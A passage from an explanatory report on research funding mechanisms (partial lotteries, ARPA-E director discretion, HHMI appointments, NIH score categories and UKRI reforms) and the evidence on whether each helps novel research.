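Most evaluations of lotteries have looked at who won and how applicants felt about the process. At Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, a jury picked some projects from a pool of vetted proposals, and a lottery picked others. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* reports that the grant holders were a more varied group, with more women and early-career researchers, and that the jury's and the lottery's picks did not differ in publications or patent applications. If the jury had no advantage over chance, the foundation lost little by using the draw. These measures do not show whether the lottery's picks were more novel.

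The only study with outcome data on novelty seems to be an evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* explains that the programme offers grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Applications are anonymous. The fund's board screens them, and an international jury then decides which are fundable. The jury funds some of these outright, and others go into a draw.

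*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) measured the novelty of applicants' earlier papers, partly by how many different fields the papers drew on. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with a 10.5-percentage-point higher chance of funding among proposals in the lottery and a 2.0-point lower chance among the others. The evaluators conclude that the lottery gives novelty more weight in selection.

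That conclusion is hard to accept, because a fair draw gives every proposal in it the same chance, however novel the applicant's earlier papers are. The same analysis gives an effect of 53 percentage points for the disruption of those papers, which is barely believable for any selection process. Either these estimates are mostly due to chance, or the records do not cleanly separate the draw from the jury's decisions. The 2.0-point disadvantage outside the draw is more plausible. It suggests that even a programme for unconventional ideas may turn away people with unusual records, although an applicant's past papers may not resemble the new proposal.

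Winning a grant seemed to change what people worked on. Grant holders' later papers drew on a wider mix of fields than those of unsuccessful applicants, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Vingre and colleagues found no detectable change in two other measures, disruption and how much a paper's text differed from earlier work. Grant holders' citations varied more than those of people with the fund's standard project grants. These results concern the money and its conditions, not the lottery, since they include projects that the jury chose outright.

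In the evaluators' survey, 21% of grant holders reported a failure during the project. Over half the funded projects would not have gone ahead without the grant, according to the people who ran them. Grant holders had raised €47.5 million in further funding, about three times the programme's total spending, but some of them would presumably have won other grants anyway.

A lottery could also help indirectly by encouraging people to submit ideas they would otherwise hold back, but the surveys show little sign of this. Only 60% of the Austrian grant holders and 48% of unfunded applicants knew about the draw when they applied. In New Zealand, 69% of applicants said the lottery had not changed how they approached the application.

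Applicants' support for a lottery depends partly on whether they were funded. In Austria, 81% of grant holders found the lottery acceptable for this programme, compared with 57% of unfunded applicants. About half the unfunded applicants thought it increased the risk of funding poor projects. Opposition was lower in New Zealand, where 25% of respondents to the survey by Liu and colleagues thought random selection was inappropriate for Explorer Grants, though respondents were less keen on using it for other grants.

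Some funders now hold the draw before anyone reviews a proposal. For the 2025 Villum Experiment, the Villum Foundation received 1,207 expressions of interest and drew 350 people who could then submit an application. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* examines a similar scheme at a German foundation that supports new ideas in university teaching, and reports more women among the winners and a lower estimated cost. Holding the draw first saves applicants and reviewers time, but it does not reduce any novelty penalty, because the proposals that are drawn still face the same reviewers. In the Villum draw, it also meant that 71% of the ideas never reached anyone with a golden ticket.

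### Letting a programme manager choose

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency, funds ambitious energy technology. It collects reviews from outside experts, but a programme director decides which projects to recommend, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Directors are technical experts who serve for about three years, so they don't need to build a long record of safe choices at the agency.

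In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Three reviewers, on average, had scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how often directors departed from the reviews by working out which proposals would have won if each programme had funded the same number in order of mean score. They found that 55% of the completed projects had scored too low to win this way. If the directors had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been about 69%.

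Directors favoured proposals that divided the reviewers. Among proposals with the same mean score, those with one standard deviation more disagreement were about 6 percentage points more likely to be selected. An increase of one standard deviation in the mean score was associated with a difference of about 17 points. When the researchers left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the result for disagreement was no longer statistically significant, but directors still preferred proposals with at least one very high score. A low score from another reviewer did not seem to deter them.

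The reviewers' comments mattered too. If one of three reviewers called a proposal "creative", its chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher than that of a proposal with the same mean score and no such comment. The word appeared in only 2% of reviews, so this result comes from a small number of proposals. "Novel" was much more common but made no detectable difference to selection.

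ARPA-E's outside reviewers did not seem to dislike novelty or risk. Reviews that described a proposal as "innovative" or "risky" had higher scores on average than other reviews, and those that used "novel" had about the same. The agency openly asks for high-risk ideas, which may affect how reviewers treat them. Reviewers also choose words to match their scores, so one who disliked an unusual idea might have called it "unrealistic" instead.

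Goldstein and Kearney examined whether the directors had chosen well by looking at 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015. Projects with low mean scores were about as likely as the others to lead to a paper, a patent application or progress towards the market, but the sample is too small to rule out large differences. For example, low-scoring projects were an estimated 2.6 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application, with a 95% interval from roughly −20 to +25. Projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, although this was one of many comparisons.

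The more serious gap is that nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved, so the directors may have turned away better projects than the ones they picked. The study also covers only the first few years, while ARPA-E aims to change the energy system over decades. The clearest conclusion is that experts who are free to overrule reviewers will do so, partly to back proposals that divide reviewers.

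This freedom lets a single director's friendships or pet theories shape a whole programme, whereas a panel of ten can dilute those of any one member. ARPA-E's short terms and outside reviews provide some protection, so a funder that gave directors the same discretion without these safeguards would be taking a bigger risk.

### Funding people for longer

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder, supports people instead of projects, so one failure need not end a scientist's funding. It appoints biomedical researchers for renewable terms of several years, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. NIH project grants usually have shorter cycles and more specific plans.

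In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similar early-career achievements. After their appointment, the investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also published more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before. Taking bigger risks would increase both hits and failures, but so would publishing more papers, which the investigators also did. Their research topics also changed in ways that suggest they were exploring new questions.

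Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work. It is stronger than the evidence for golden tickets or lotteries because it comes from real grants and from comparing recipients' results with those of similar scientists. But the institute looks for people on the verge of important work, and its selectors may have noticed promise that past publications did not show. The appointments also combine money, prestige, time and freedom, so we cannot tell from the comparison which one mattered.

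ERC grants are also long and generous, but they did not make established researchers detectably more likely to publish highly novel work. This may be because ERC applicants still have to propose a project, while Howard Hughes investigators can drop theirs.

Choosing people also moves the problem to an earlier stage. A panel that selects on track record may pass over newcomers, and ERC applicants with very unusual papers were less likely to win grants. The money a funder commits to one long appointment could also support several smaller projects by people who have never had a grant.

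### NIH's plan to hide exact scores

Having ended funding lines, NIH proposed a further step in August 2026. Under notice NOT-OD-26-088, NIH (2026) would stop releasing panel means and percentile ranks. Reviewers would still score applications as they do now, but applicants and NIH's own staff would see only one of three categories:

- "most competitive", for the best 25% of scores
- "competitive", for the next 25%
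- "not discussed", for the rest

NIH argues that scores are imprecise estimates and that staff rely on them too heavily. With categories, staff would have to pay more attention to the written reviews and could weigh an application against the institute's priorities and its other projects. NIH adds that NSF and the US energy and agriculture departments already work without releasing such scores.

The proposal could help a novel application that reviewers have marked down slightly. Applications at the 8th and 20th percentiles would look the same to staff, who could pick the more original one. But a larger deduction would still hurt its chances. If reviewers took half a standard deviation off a typical application, its chance of reaching the top category would fall from 25% to 12%, and its chance of being discussed from 50% to 31%. Staff would have to favour novelty strongly to make up for the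 loss, and NIH's notice does not ask them to favour it.

Marcum (2026) argues in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review* that the change would hurt applicants. Someone just outside the top quarter might need only a small revision, while someone near the 50th percentile may need a new plan, but both would receive the same label. He expects staff to build their own unofficial rankings from the written reviews, which would take time and leave no record. He also thinks published scores protect against political interference because they let outsiders check whether an agency has passed over better-rated work.

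The last objection matters most for novelty. Discretion helps unusual ideas only if the people who have it want to fund them. ARPA-E's directors apparently did, but NIH staff would follow their institutes' priorities, which may have nothing to do with originality. Hiding the scores would make it harder to tell whether staff had used their discretion to fund unusual ideas. It could also hold back research on peer review, since studies such as Li and Agha's depended on NIH scores. NIH would still calculate the scores, so it could avoid this by sharing them with researchers later.

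Marcum wants NIH to go in the opposite direction and publish the scores of all applications, funded and unfunded. That would make it much easier to test directly for the novelty penalty. But applicants might object to having their rejections made public, and reviewers might write more cautiously. The comment period on NIH's proposal closed on 13 October 2026.

### Faster assessment in the UK

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, announced eight changes to grant assessment in September 2026. Its main aims are to cope with a growing number of applications, which people partly blame on AI writing tools, and to make decisions much faster by 2031. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, lists the measures:

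- limits on the number of applications
- fewer, larger and longer awards
- more freedom for programme directors over how to assess applications
- trials of scoring that weights several criteria separately
- early sifting by UKRI staff
- in-person verification
- distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals
- AI-assisted assessment

None of these changes is mainly meant to remedy a novelty penalty, and some could make one worse. When a funder limits applications, universities usually have to decide which ones to submit. A 2023 review for UKRI warned that universities may be less experienced at selection and could introduce bias. A university that can enter only one proposal has a good reason to pick the one most likely to please a panel. UKRI would have no record of the unusual proposals that universities chose not to submit.

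Larger and longer awards could give researchers some of the freedom that Howard Hughes investigators have. But funders would then make fewer awards, so each decision would matter more, and a panel may be less willing to take a risk on a large grant. Salmon quotes Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, as saying that in the humanities and social sciences "bigger isn't always better".

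Distributed review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals, brings in many more reviewers than a normal panel. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review* describes a trial in which each person assessed four or five proposals, and some had never reviewed a grant application before. Stafford concludes that luck plays a large part in who gets funded. A wider range of reviewers might include someone who appreciates an unusual idea, but applicants also have a reason to be harsh on their competitors.

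If UKRI let one AI model rank proposals, there would be the same risk of uniform mistakes as with AI assessment at conferences, but UKRI says human judgement will remain central to its decisions.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Evidence that it helps novel work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden ticket | Averaging hides one reviewer's strong support | Displaces proposals with better panel means | Weak: no outcome study of real tickets, and no average citation benefit in a simulation |
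| Anonymous review | Reviewers rely on reputation and personal ties | Harder to judge whether the applicant can do the work | Weak: may help newcomers, but novel proposals scored lower in an anonymous experiment |
| Partial lottery | Reviewers' tastes decide between proposals of similar quality | Lower average quality if the draw is wide | Weak: a reasonable argument, but unreliable data on novelty |
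| Lottery before review | Too many applications | Good ideas lost by chance | None: it leaves reviewers' judgements unchanged |
| Programme-manager discretion | Averaging, and panels' caution about divisive work | One person's biases matter more | Moderate that managers back divisive proposals, weak that the results are better |
| Longer funding for people | Fear that one failure will end a career | Fewer people funded, and an advantage for those with strong records | Moderate: more hits and new topics, but no random assignment |
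| Broad score categories at NIH | Too much weight on small differences in score | Less feedback and less public scrutiny | None yet: NIH has only proposed the change |
| UKRI's assessment reforms | Slow decisions and too many applications | Universities may hold back unusual proposals | None yet: UKRI announced them in September 2026 |
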